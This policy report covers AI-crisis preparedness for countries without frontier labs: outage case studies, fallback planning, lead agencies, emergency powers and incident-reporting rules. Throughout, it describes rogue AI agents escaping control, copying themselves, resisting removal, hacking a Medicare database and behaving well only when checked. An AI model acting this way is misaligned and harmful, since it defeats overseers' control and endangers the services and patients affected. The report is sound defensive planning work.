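At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. The corrected file was timestamped 05:27, 78 minutes later (SecurityWeek, 2024), but the faulty update had already affected many computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many were in organisations that ran critical services. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its software installations were back online by 29 July.

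The repair took so long because someone had to fix each crashed computer by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned the internet connections of 2,232 American hospitals and found disruptions at 759. In one set of scans, covering 52 hospital organisations, the median outage lasted 5.1 hours. In another, 7.8% of outages lasted more than 48 hours. These durations are approximate because the scans ran every few hours. The scans also didn't show what happened inside the hospitals, where some staff may have kept working by other means.

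CrowdStrike's error shows how far a fault can spread through software that many organisations give deep access to their machines. It is a weaker guide to how long an AI crisis would last. The crisis could be shorter, because a provider could restore an online model for all its customers at once, without anyone visiting each computer. It could also be longer, because a runaway agent might resist removal or move to new machines, which the faulty file didn't do.

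The Daejeon fire began on 26 September 2025, during a battery move that the centre had ordered as a fire precaution. MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025) reports that the fire destroyed 96 systems and that officials shut down another 551 to protect them. The outage disrupted post office deliveries, digital identity cards and cremation bookings. The shutdown stopped nearly six times as many systems as the fire destroyed, and a government that closes a whole data centre to cut off a suspect AI service could face a similar ratio.

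The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reported, using figures obtained by a member of parliament, that only 28 of the centre's systems had a standby server ready to take over. None of the 96 destroyed systems had one. The fire also wiped out work files that about 191,000 officials had saved on a shared drive, which had no outside backup. Full restoration took 95 days. The government owned the centre, so the fire also shows that domestic ownership does not by itself provide a fallback. It offers little evidence about untrustworthy AI, because everyone could see which machines had burned.

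In early March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Amazon divides its UAE region into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes took out two zones at once, so this safeguard failed (Christian, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, 2026). Several large banks and the ride-hailing and food-delivery platform Careem had outages.

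Many organisations could not switch to a data centre abroad because the law required them to keep their data in the country. By 10 March, the UAE's central bank had temporarily allowed banks to move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). A government could draft such a waiver before a crisis and note in the register which services would need it.

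The Gulf case is a good guide to losing a building but not to losing a model, because moving to another region would not have helped a customer whose model had been withdrawn worldwide. Early recovery estimates are unreliable in either situation. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026) quoted Amazon's estimate of "at least a day" to restore power and connectivity fully. Six months later, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon had said it could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Most customers had by then resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. In South Korea, the government first expected to need up to a month to restore the 96 destroyed systems, as Lee (2025) reported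 in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. A fallback should be able to run for several times as long as the first official recovery estimate.

### Comparing the fallbacks

Four fallbacks are realistic for most countries without a frontier lab. Their speeds assume that staff have prepared and practised the switch.

| Fallback | Cost | Speed | Shared weaknesses |
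|---|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Low to prepare, high to run for weeks | About an hour or two | Too few trained staff; records and phones may depend on the failed system |
| Second foreign supplier | Moderate: a standby contract and a second connection to maintain | Minutes to hours | Same home government, cloud or login service; other customers switch at the same time |
| Locally run open-weight model | Moderate: a server, specialists and regular testing | Hours | Imported chips; local power; possibly the same faults as the failed model |
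| Reserved domestic compute | High, because costly chips stand idle or displace other work | Minutes to hours | Imported chips; one fire or attack can stop it; useless without a model to run |

Manual operation is the only fallback that needs no AI, which makes it the safest choice when nobody knows which models to trust, but people lose the skill. The CrowdStrike update crashed 45,000 computers at Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* reported that the system's head of preparedness guessed that perhaps half the workforce had never really worked on paper. The system has since added boxes to its paper forms to prompt doctors for the drug, dose and time. It also trains staff to use computers that save essential records locally and work without a network. Maintaining these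 skills takes up some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

Switching to a second foreign supplier reduces quality the least, but if both suppliers are American, the same export order could cover both. The second supplier might also lack spare capacity. Haranas quotes the head of an Amazon partner company saying that AI computing capacity is already scarce, and in a crisis thousands of customers could seek it on the same day.

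An open-weight model avoids the risk of withdrawal because the government already has a copy. Brookings recommends keeping such models for times when access to proprietary ones is restricted, and notes that Chinese models close to the frontier are available very cheaply. Technicians still have to adapt the model to the task and test it. A fallback model trained on the failed model's outputs may make some of the same mistakes, so the register should record where each fallback model came from.

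Reserved domestic compute, often called sovereign compute, gives such a model somewhere to run, but in most countries it would still depend on foreign suppliers. Japan's planned Noetra cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction, according to Brookings. Gupta notes that the more than 38,000 AI chips deployed under India's national programme are all foreign hardware. An export ban would not necessarily stop chips that are already installed, but the owner could struggle to replace or add to them. Brookings suggests that countries jointly buy and maintain stockpiles.

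Large projects are also expensive. The European Union is seeking bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and a target of at least €20 billion from private investors. A fallback for a few essential services would need far less money. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UAE's central bank has taken a narrower approach with a "sovereign financial cloud" for the institutions it licenses, built with the cloud provider Core42. Setting aside capacity for one sector should be easier than doing so for a whole economy, though after the March strikes the bank would have good reason to keep a copy of the data abroad.

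### A hospital network with a four-hour tolerance

The invented country's hospitals use an AI service that sorts 6,000 laboratory results a day and alerts doctors to the urgent ones. Doctors judge that an urgent result can safely wait four hours. The register entry looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Supplier | A local software company |
| Model | A foreign frontier model, bought through a reseller |
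| Cloud region | One region abroad |
| Identity service | A foreign login service, also used by the local backup server |
| Chips | Foreign-owned in the cloud; one imported server at home |
| Cables | Two, landing at the same station |
| Who can switch it off | Developer, its government, cloud company, reseller, software company, login service, health ministry |
| Tolerance | Four hours |
| Replacement | Staff with paper and telephones, then an open-weight model on the local server |
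| Last full test | Never |

Results arrive at 250 an hour. Reading a result and phoning the doctor if necessary takes one person six minutes on average, so 25 people can keep pace. The network plans for 30, who can handle 300 results an hour.

If the service disappears, the hospitals need 10 minutes to notice, 20 to decide and an hour to get people into place. By then, 375 results are waiting. The team processes 50 more results an hour than arrive, so it clears the backlog in seven and a half hours, and no result waits much longer than an hour and a half. Waiting for the service to return would be a poor plan, because more than half of the hospital organisations in the smaller CrowdStrike sample were down for longer than four hours.

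If only 15 of the 30 can work on paper, the fallback starts on time but still fails, because they handle 150 results an hour and the queue keeps growing. A result that arrives three and three-quarter hours into the outage waits the full four hours, and every later one waits longer. The register therefore has to record how much work a fallback can handle as well as how soon it starts.

Keeping thirty people on duty around the clock also takes 720 staff hours a day, or nearly 13,000 over an interruption as long as June's. Hospitals that lose their systems to a cyberattack work without them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike outage. The network therefore wants the open-weight model to take over on the first day, with a few people checking its work. But the register shows that nobody could get into the local server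 if the foreign login service also went down. A separate local login would fix this cheaply.

An untrustworthy service is much harder to recover from. If it had been missing urgent results for 36 hours before anyone noticed, staff would have 9,000 old results to recheck. The 30 people could recheck only 50 an hour while keeping up with new results, so they would need seven and a half days. Finishing within one day would take 63 people, and many patients would already have waited too long.

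Early detection takes less work. Suppose staff recheck 120 randomly chosen results a day, which takes about 12 hours of work. If the service mishandles 3% of results at random, the sample has about a 97% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97¹²⁰). One error proves little, since the service normally makes some mistakes, but a sudden rise would justify a closer look. Staff should choose the sample after the service has processed the results, so that a model cannot behave well only when someone is checking.

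If the ministry has to cut the service off but can safely wait about an hour, it can call in the 30 people first and avoid the backlog. If the agent is already altering patient records, the hospitals should cut the service off at once and accept the backlog.

### How a register goes wrong

Officials usually get information about a service from the people who run it, who may answer a different question from the one officials had in mind. The Daejeon centre said it backed up more than 60% of its major systems' data every day. That could be true even though only 28 systems had standby servers, but a copy of the data is no use without a machine to run it on. It is better to ask how many hours it would take to restart a service on other equipment than to ask whether it has a backup.

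Operators also tend to leave out their users' losses when they estimate damage. The centre put the damage at 59.7 billion won, or 107 billion at replacement cost, while an analysis for the auditors put it at 351.1 billion won (about $261 million). The higher figure included social costs, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), so the centre was not necessarily hiding anything. Still, the gap suggests that hospitals and their doctors, rather than a software supplier, should set the tolerance for a hospital system. The register's staff also need a right to inspect. Five months before the fire, an official at the centre turned away fire inspectors, saying the server rooms were a security zone.

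A register can be outdated or inaccessible when officials need it. For 13 days after the fire, the South Korean government believed 647 systems were down. It learned the correct number, 709, only after restoring N-TOPS, the internal management system (The Asia Business Daily, *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*). A register of AI systems is even harder to keep current because suppliers can replace a model overnight without changing the contract. Gupta wants states to disclose the hardware, model and data behind their military AI and to update the disclosure whenever any of them changes materially. The same rule would suit hospitals and banks.

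Untested entries can be worse than blank ones, because officials will rely on them. The Daejeon centre's 2025 manual set no target recovery times, so staff began with the most badly damaged rooms instead of the most important services. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore. The only convincing evidence that hospitals can tolerate four hours without the AI service is a day on which they switched it off and kept up with the work.

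Preparing a fallback after a disaster can cost about as much as the disaster did. South Korea's parliament approved 343.4 billion won for better disaster recovery and a gradual move out of the ageing Daejeon centre, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. That is close to the auditors' estimate of the damage. A register costs little by comparison, but a complete one would also show an attacker which few companies to hit. Officials should limit access to the full version and give each operator only its own entries. They also need a recent printed copy, because during an attack by AI agents they might not trust any computer that holds the file.

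## Deciding who leads and with what legal powers

The hospital plan in the invented country allows 20 minutes to decide whether to switch to paper, which is realistic only if everyone knows who makes that decision. If the health ministry, the cyber agency and the software company each wait for another to act, the hospitals could use up their four hours before anyone calls in extra staff. A government therefore has to choose a lead body in advance and decide who may give orders to hospitals, data centres and power companies.

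### Three possible lead bodies

Most governments could give the lead to a cyber agency, a civil-protection authority (which coordinates the response to floods, fires and similar emergencies) or an AI safety institute.

A cyber agency already works with network operators and knows how to remove an intruder. A runaway model may also look like an ordinary intrusion at first, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), cites WannaCry, a ransomware attack that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its technical credibility enabled it to coordinate the response. However, a cyber agency may look for a human attacker and miss signs that an AI specialist would recognise. It also has little to offer in the withdrawal scenario, where there is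 no intrusion and the hospitals mainly need staff.

A civil-protection authority is used to acting before anyone understands the cause of an emergency. It can call on hospitals, local governments and fuel suppliers to limit damage, which is most of what a country without a frontier lab can do. But it can't judge whether a model has stopped running, and it may not act until the harm is visible. It also doesn't usually deal with the companies and experts it would need. In Australia, most of the developers, data-centre operators and AI experts the government would need are unfamiliar with its emergency system, according to The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026).

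An AI safety institute understands the models best and often knows people at the companies that make them. But most institutes are research bodies with no power to give orders and little reason to keep staff on duty at night. An institute would also be investigating itself if it led the response to an incident like the British one of July 2026, which began with the institute's own tests.

### Australia before and after the Medicare breach

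Australia more or less defaulted to cyber arrangements. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 left AI incidents to the existing crisis framework while officials worked out how AI harms fit into it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) is responsible for that framework, which the government used for Covid-19, floods, cyclones and cyber incidents between 2020 and 2023, according to the national auditor, ANAO.

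PM&C's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* assigns each listed hazard a lead minister, a lead senior official and a coordinating agency. For cyber incidents, the cyber security minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates. If a hazard isn't listed, PM&C consults the National Emergency Management Agency and others, then chooses an agency based on where the impacts mainly fall. That rule would be hard to apply to a runaway model, because in the first hours nobody may know where most of the harm will occur. PM&C says the latest version, 4.1 (September 2025), made only minor administrative changes.

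The Strategist argued in February 2026 that AI incidents do not fit the framework's definition of a cyber incident, which covers "unwanted or unexpected" events that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. When a model evades its operator and copies itself, it argued, the harm comes from autonomous behaviour and no system has been compromised.

This part of the argument is weak. A model that copies itself onto other people's computers compromises them, and the definition doesn't require a malicious human. Even a sudden withdrawal would affect the availability of hospital systems, so all three of the invented country's scenarios could count as cyber incidents in Australia. The article's other example, a chatbot that coaches someone in making a biological weapon, falls outside the definition, but it is misuse rather than loss of control.

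The article's better argument is the practical one that officials who treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident will be unsure who leads, call in the wrong people and follow the wrong plan. The government had a chance to test this a few months later, in June 2026, when a rogue OpenAI agent hacked a database of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, as So reported in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026).

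The government's review of the episode, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, concluded that government procedures were well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity, but were not designed to identify and respond to a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its policy, regulatory and strategic implications early enough across government. PM&C wants technical agencies to share information faster with the National Cyber Security Coordinator and with each other.

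The review treats the immediate cyber damage as less important than what the incident revealed about Australia's preparedness. It is therefore good evidence that a cyber agency can be slow to recognise an AI crisis, but weak evidence that another body should lead the technical response. Requiring the agency to call the AI safety institute and the prime minister's department whenever an AI agent may be involved would solve much of the problem.

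The Strategist proposes a separate AI category in the framework, with its own plan for bringing developers, experts and data-centre operators into the government's crisis meetings. PM&C instead wants every agency that leads on a hazard to reassess its plans, because it expects AI to change the likelihood, severity and consequences of many kinds of hazard. The government could do both. Version 3.3 of the framework added an annex for cyber incidents, and a similar annex for AI could name who leads the response to a runaway model, while the health and energy agencies revised their own plans.

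Changing the framework would not by itself give anyone more legal power. Australia's main law for dealing with the owners of essential services is the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which supports risk management, information sharing and, in some cases, emergency assistance. According to an article in The Strategist, the arrangements under the Act don't treat frontier AI computing and the running of models as a distinct source of risk. The article recommends a review to make sure the arrangements clearly cover providers of high-end AI computing. Otherwise, it could be unclear whether an official with authority over a power station also has authority over the chips running a runaway model.

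The government has since gone further than the National AI Plan. On 10 November 2026, it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The recommendations include considering compulsory incident reporting but do not yet require it. The government also announced an AI safety regulator to enforce legislated standards on every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported plans for "significant penalties".

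The new regulator could give companies a reason to prevent incidents and report them promptly. But it wouldn't settle who leads during a crisis, and a fine would do little if a developer wanted to stop its model but couldn't.

### China's emergency plan as a model

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The detail is in separate guidance from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which published a draft in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. This is more modest than The Strategist suggests when it calls China the only country with a national plan for responding to an AI crisis.

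TC260 set four levels of severity and ten categories of incident. It divided the response into four phases:

- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction.

The phases come from China's general Emergency Response Law, so an official who has dealt with a flood already knows the sequence. A small country could copy this approach with little effort. If a level 2 AI incident triggered the same calls and meetings as a level 2 flood, staff would have less to learn.

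However, China is a poor example of a break with cyber arrangements, because a cybersecurity committee wrote the guidance and took the ten categories from an existing standard for security incidents. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's current measures deal mainly with harmful content and security, and that its preparations for catastrophic risks remain underdeveloped.

The greater difference is that China hosts frontier developers. Under rules issued in 2023, companies must register many public-facing generative models and pass a security assessment before release. Under TC260's guidance, AI service providers should also monitor their models and act on emergencies. In a country without a frontier lab, the first two phases would have to rely on alternatives such as a dependency register and warnings from abroad.

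### What AI safety institutes can do now

In their August 2026 study of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found that eleven had an AI safety institute or a similar evaluation body. Only the European Union's AI Office can act on its evaluation results. The others can publish results or advise a ministry, but they cannot make a developer change a model.

| Jurisdiction | How advanced models are tested | What the evaluation body can order |
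|---|---|---|
| Australia | The institute tests models, joins international exercises and has agreements with frontier labs | Nothing; it advises agencies and regulators |
| Canada | The government tests models, and developers take part by agreement | Nothing |
| Japan | The government tests models, and developers take part by agreement; suppliers to the state must also meet procurement requirements | Nothing |
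| South Korea | A 2025 law places risk-management duties on AI companies | Nothing; the duties come from the law, not the institute |
| Singapore | The government publishes testing methods and has undertaken to test frontier models | Nothing |
| India | The government publishes guidelines that developers need not follow | Nothing |
| European Union | The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them; the AI Office can run its own evaluations | Information, measures to reduce a risk, and the restriction or withdrawal of a model |

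The AI Office's legal basis is the AI Act, which also provides for fines. Australia's AI Safety Institute, by contrast, originated in the National AI Plan and is part of the industry department. The responsible minister, Tim Ayres, said it would advise rather than regulate and was modelled on the British and Canadian institutes, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*. Canada has renamed its institute the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute and committed in its 2026 strategy to expanding it.

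Even the AI Office's powers would be of limited help, because a withdrawal order can stop a company from offering a model in the EU but cannot stop escaped copies that nobody is selling. The Office is also short of resources for its work, according to research that Schwab and colleagues cite.

The institutes in smaller economies have little money. The Australian institute's budget is A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and A$7.9 million a year after that, according to Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, put Singapore's budget at around A$11 million a year and Canada's at around A$50 million over five years. It compared these with the roughly A$460 million that Britain allocated its institute in the 2025 spending review.

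Such budgets leave little money for crisis work. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, so keeping three specialists on duty at all times would take about 15. At A$200,000 a year each, they would cost A$3 million, about 40% of the Australian institute's average annual budget. AAP reported that the institute was still recruiting.

Other parts of government often have the powers that the institutes lack. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI, and 48% can enforce rules. Of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI, only four can: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. A government may therefore do better to connect its institute to a telecommunications or financial regulator than to create new powers for the institute.

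These counts probably understate what governments can do in an emergency. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security law, and a general emergency law that doesn't mention AI would not have met their criteria. Formal powers can also be a poor guide to how much influence a government has in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence. Neither kind of pressure would work on a foreign developer that needs nothing from the government applying it.

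### Whether an institute should have crisis powers

Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes to have formal, funded roles in crisis response, with staff close to political decision-makers. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with frontier labs, which give them access that other public bodies lack. They could also be a trusted source of information when the public doesn't believe the companies. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that governments would have to deal with rival agencies and make sure the institutes had political legitimacy.

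Britain's handling of WannaCry shows that a new technical body can coordinate a crisis response if people respect its expertise. But that body specialised in cyber security and WannaCry was a cyberattack, so this doesn't show that a research institute could direct hospitals and power companies.

An institute with the power to issue orders could also lose the cooperation its work depends on. Britain's institute tests the models companies choose to submit, and Australia's works with frontier labs under memorandums of understanding. A developer might share less if it expected a bad test result to lead to a ban. The risk is greatest for a small country, because ending the arrangement would hardly affect the developer.

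This objection is plausible but largely untested, since almost no evaluation body has had such powers. Voluntary cooperation also has a mixed record. PM&C found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure of the Medicare breach to Services Australia, the affected agency, inadequate, though it described the company's later engagement as constructive. It concluded that cooperation should rest on requirements to share information promptly.

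A government can avoid much of the conflict by giving the institute a crisis role without the power to issue orders. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend formal roles for institutes and, separately, emergency powers for governments. The institute could have a duty to advise within an hour and a guaranteed place in crisis meetings, while another body signed the orders. Australia seems to be moving toward this arrangement, with an advisory institute and a planned regulator. Developers would still know that the institute's advice could lead to an order, so the government might promise not to use voluntary test results as grounds for fines.

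The invented country gives the lead to its civil-protection authority, which already handles coordination and keeps services running, the capabilities the country ranked first and second. The cyber agency is responsible for containment and can act before the first meeting. The country is too small for an institute, so it places three AI specialists in the cyber agency, with a direct line to the head of civil protection. A country with a strong cyber agency and a civil-protection service that deals only with floods might reasonably give the lead to the cyber agency. One body should lead from the first call to the end, because changing leaders during a crisis wastes time.

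### The powers a plan needs

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have emergency powers ready in advance, including powers to obtain data quickly and to impose temporary restrictions on operations. On its own territory, a country without a frontier lab needs four. The invented country might divide them up like this:

| Power | Example of an order | Who may give it | Lasts for |
|---|---|---|---|
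| Compel information | A data centre must identify the customer using certain chips and preserve its records | Duty officer at the cyber agency | 14 days |
| Isolate a system | A hospital must disconnect an AI agent from patient records | Duty officer at the cyber agency | 72 hours |
| Stop a customer's computing | A data centre must suspend an account | Head of the cyber agency or a named deputy | 24 hours |
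| Direct infrastructure operators | The power company must switch to manual control | Head of civil protection, with a minister's agreement | 72 hours |

Officials first need the power to compel information, because they cannot stop a customer they haven't identified. The law should cover cloud companies, resellers, data centres and any local offices of foreign developers. Wilkinson and colleagues would require each request to have reasonable grounds and respect data protection principles. The power won't cover records held only at a developer's headquarters abroad.

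None of the four powers should depend on evidence of a crime. When an AI agent acts without human direction, there may be no criminal to find, and officials could lose days looking for one. The Australian definition of a cyber incident is useful because it requires only that an event be unwanted or unexpected.

Before isolating a system, the duty officer should check the dependency register and call the ministry responsible. If an agent is already doing harm, the officer can make the call immediately after isolating the system.

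An order to stop a customer's computing should identify an account or a set of chips rather than a person, since the escaped copies in the domestic copies scenario run on chips rented under false names. It also needs to cover any replacement account the same customer opens. Data-centre staff must be able to verify the order, because an attacker could use a forged one to shut down a hospital's systems.

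Infrastructure operators may need exemptions from some rules as well as orders. The invented country could draft a waiver like the one that let Emirati banks move data abroad in March, and others covering limits on staff hours or the purchase of emergency equipment.

None of these powers would have helped a hospital that lost access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in June, because no foreign government could have made Anthropic disobey its own government.

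### Time limits, review and compensation

Emergency powers over computing are open to abuse. An official who can suspend any account in the country's largest data centre could use that power against a newspaper or an opposition party. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny, limits set by the courts and strict transparency rules.

They also suggest that emergency powers should come into force automatically when certain conditions are met. This would save time, but a named person should still approve every order, because otherwise a single false alarm could shut down a data centre. The conditions should refer to effects that officials can observe. A rule requiring proof that a developer had lost control would have been useless to Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents were attacking it.

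Time limits should be shorter for the more harmful orders. In the invented country, an order to suspend an account lapses after 24 hours unless a judge extends it, for up to seven days at a time. To get an extension, the cyber agency has to show that the danger continues. A judge probably cannot assess the technical evidence alone and should hear from a specialist who didn't request the order. Within 60 days of the crisis, the government has to give parliament a list of every order and the reasons for it.

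Some orders will mistakenly target innocent customers, who should not have to pay for the error. Suppose the data centre rents out 10,000 AI chips at $3 an hour each. Suspending one customer with 500 chips for 24 hours would cost $36,000 in rent, and closing the whole centre for the same period would cost $720,000. Even a small state can afford these amounts. The customers' own losses could be much larger, particularly if one of them is a bank, so the law has to specify which losses the state will cover. The invented country pays for lost rent and the direct costs of restarting work, up to a fixed limit, and pays nothing to anyone who rented chips under a false name.

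The law should also protect operators from claims for breach of contract when they obey an order. Without that protection, a night manager at the data centre would have good reason to wait until the company's lawyers could advise.

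## Recognising a crisis: incident reports, signs and thresholds

The duty officer in the invented country can order a data centre to identify a customer at night, but someone must first notice that something is wrong. The first warning might come from the developer of the failing model, another government, or hospitals, banks and network operators at home. Developers usually find out first and know the most. But the main reporting laws require them to notify the European Union or an American state, so officials elsewhere may learn of an incident from the news.

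### Who has to report, and to whom

| Rule | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that carry systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, or in some cases the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
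| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| India's cyber rule | Organisations affected by a cyber incident | CERT-In, the national cyber response team | 6 hours |

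The code of practice sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious security breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. The European Commission has assured companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

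Accounts differ on when Article 73 took effect. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says this delays the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

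The text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it probably covers almost nothing for now, because the postponed sections include the test for whether a system is high-risk. That test starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

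The Omnibus also changes who receives incident reports. Under Article 73, a report normally goes to the member state where the incident happened. If one company makes both the high-risk system and its underlying model, the report usually goes to the AI Office instead. The Office must then promptly inform the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. After an accident in a Slovak hospital involving a provider based in Ireland, the Office could therefore inform the Irish authority before the Slovak one.

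Most of these duties begin only after serious harm. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is "serious and irreversible". A week-long outage of a payment system might not qualify. The Act also exempts testing before a model's release, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covered its July test, at least until the agents reached the open internet.

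California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It counts loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), and New York has adopted the same definition. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found only one trigger in SB 53 and the AI Act that clearly works before anyone has confirmed harm. That trigger is SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls.

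Officials in Chile or Kenya are not among the recipients of any of these reports. They would have to learn of an incident from a better-informed government, a foreign cyber team, a customer of the developer or the press. The deadlines, even India's six hours, are also too long for a country whose hospitals can manage for only four hours without an AI service.

### What a working duty needs

Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four parts, and argue that nobody can enforce it if one is missing:

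- an addressee, the body that receives the report
- a trigger, the event that has to be reported
- a period, the time allowed
- a consequence for failing to report.

Article 55 and South Korea's guidelines for financial companies both specify who must report and what triggers a report, but neither sets a fixed deadline. Article 55 is backed by fines, while the South Korean guidelines carry no penalty. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting. Nineteen of these state no consequence, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report harm from generative AI.

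Ten of the twenty jurisdictions in the study have no reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all, while France and Germany rely on EU law. Apart from EU law, no law in any of the twenty requires a model's developer to report a serious incident. The study left out the United States and China, so California's reporting duty doesn't contradict this finding.

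None of the twenty has a binding duty to report a near miss, meaning an incident that almost caused serious harm. The EU's code of practice defines near misses but lets the developer judge whether one is important enough to report. South Korea's financial guidelines are stricter on this point, since they call for a report when there is concern that an incident may occur, but they are voluntary.

Many countries use a reporting channel built for something else, such as cyberattacks, privacy breaches or money laundering. This helps because the regulator already knows the companies and staff know whom to call. But Schwab and colleagues point out that the channel keeps its original criteria for reporting. An AI incident that involves no leak of personal data, no outage and no suspicious transaction may not oblige anyone to report it, however serious it is.

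Suppose an AI agent in a hospital starts changing the priority of laboratory results. It has a valid password and permission to edit the records. No intruder has entered the network, no data has left it, and the service is running normally. Under a typical cybersecurity or privacy rule, the hospital might not have to report this until a patient died.

Changing what triggers a report is easier than building a new reporting channel. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells companies to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI, and India's cyber response team lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that must be reported within six hours. Similarly, hospitals, banks, data centres and resellers of AI services in the invented country must telephone the cyber agency within an hour if an AI agent exceeds its permissions or resists removal, or if a supplier suddenly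 withdraws a model. They must call even if nobody has been harmed, and send a written report within six hours.

The law fines organisations that knowingly fail to report, but not those that raise a false alarm in good faith. Under India's plans for a national AI incident database, reporting would carry no penalty at all. Fear of punishment could stop an operator from reporting in the first hours, when a report would be most useful.

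### What a country can observe for itself

Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" to mean that developers see most hazards first but have the least incentive to report them. Domestic signs usually appear later, but a government can collect them without a foreign company's permission.

The national cyber response team is the best place to start looking for signs of a crisis. A single hospital reporting a stolen password is routine, but five reporting the same method within an hour, used from accounts that seem to share information, would be a reason to call an AI specialist. The team can only notice this pattern if it compares reports as they arrive. EU rules already require financial companies to group computer incidents that share a cause, while SB 53 and the AI Act treat each AI incident separately.

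Telecommunications companies can often see where traffic goes and how much there is, even when encryption hides the contents. A hospital system that suddenly sends large files to an unfamiliar server would stand out. Traffic from an AI agent using a popular web service might not, which is one reason to also collect information from the organisations at each end of the connection.

Bank supervisors could notice a rise in fraud or a run of payments from newly opened accounts to cloud companies. Banks already compare fraud losses with a normal level and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Gomez and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI harms that build up gradually, though it first needs months of data from normal conditions.

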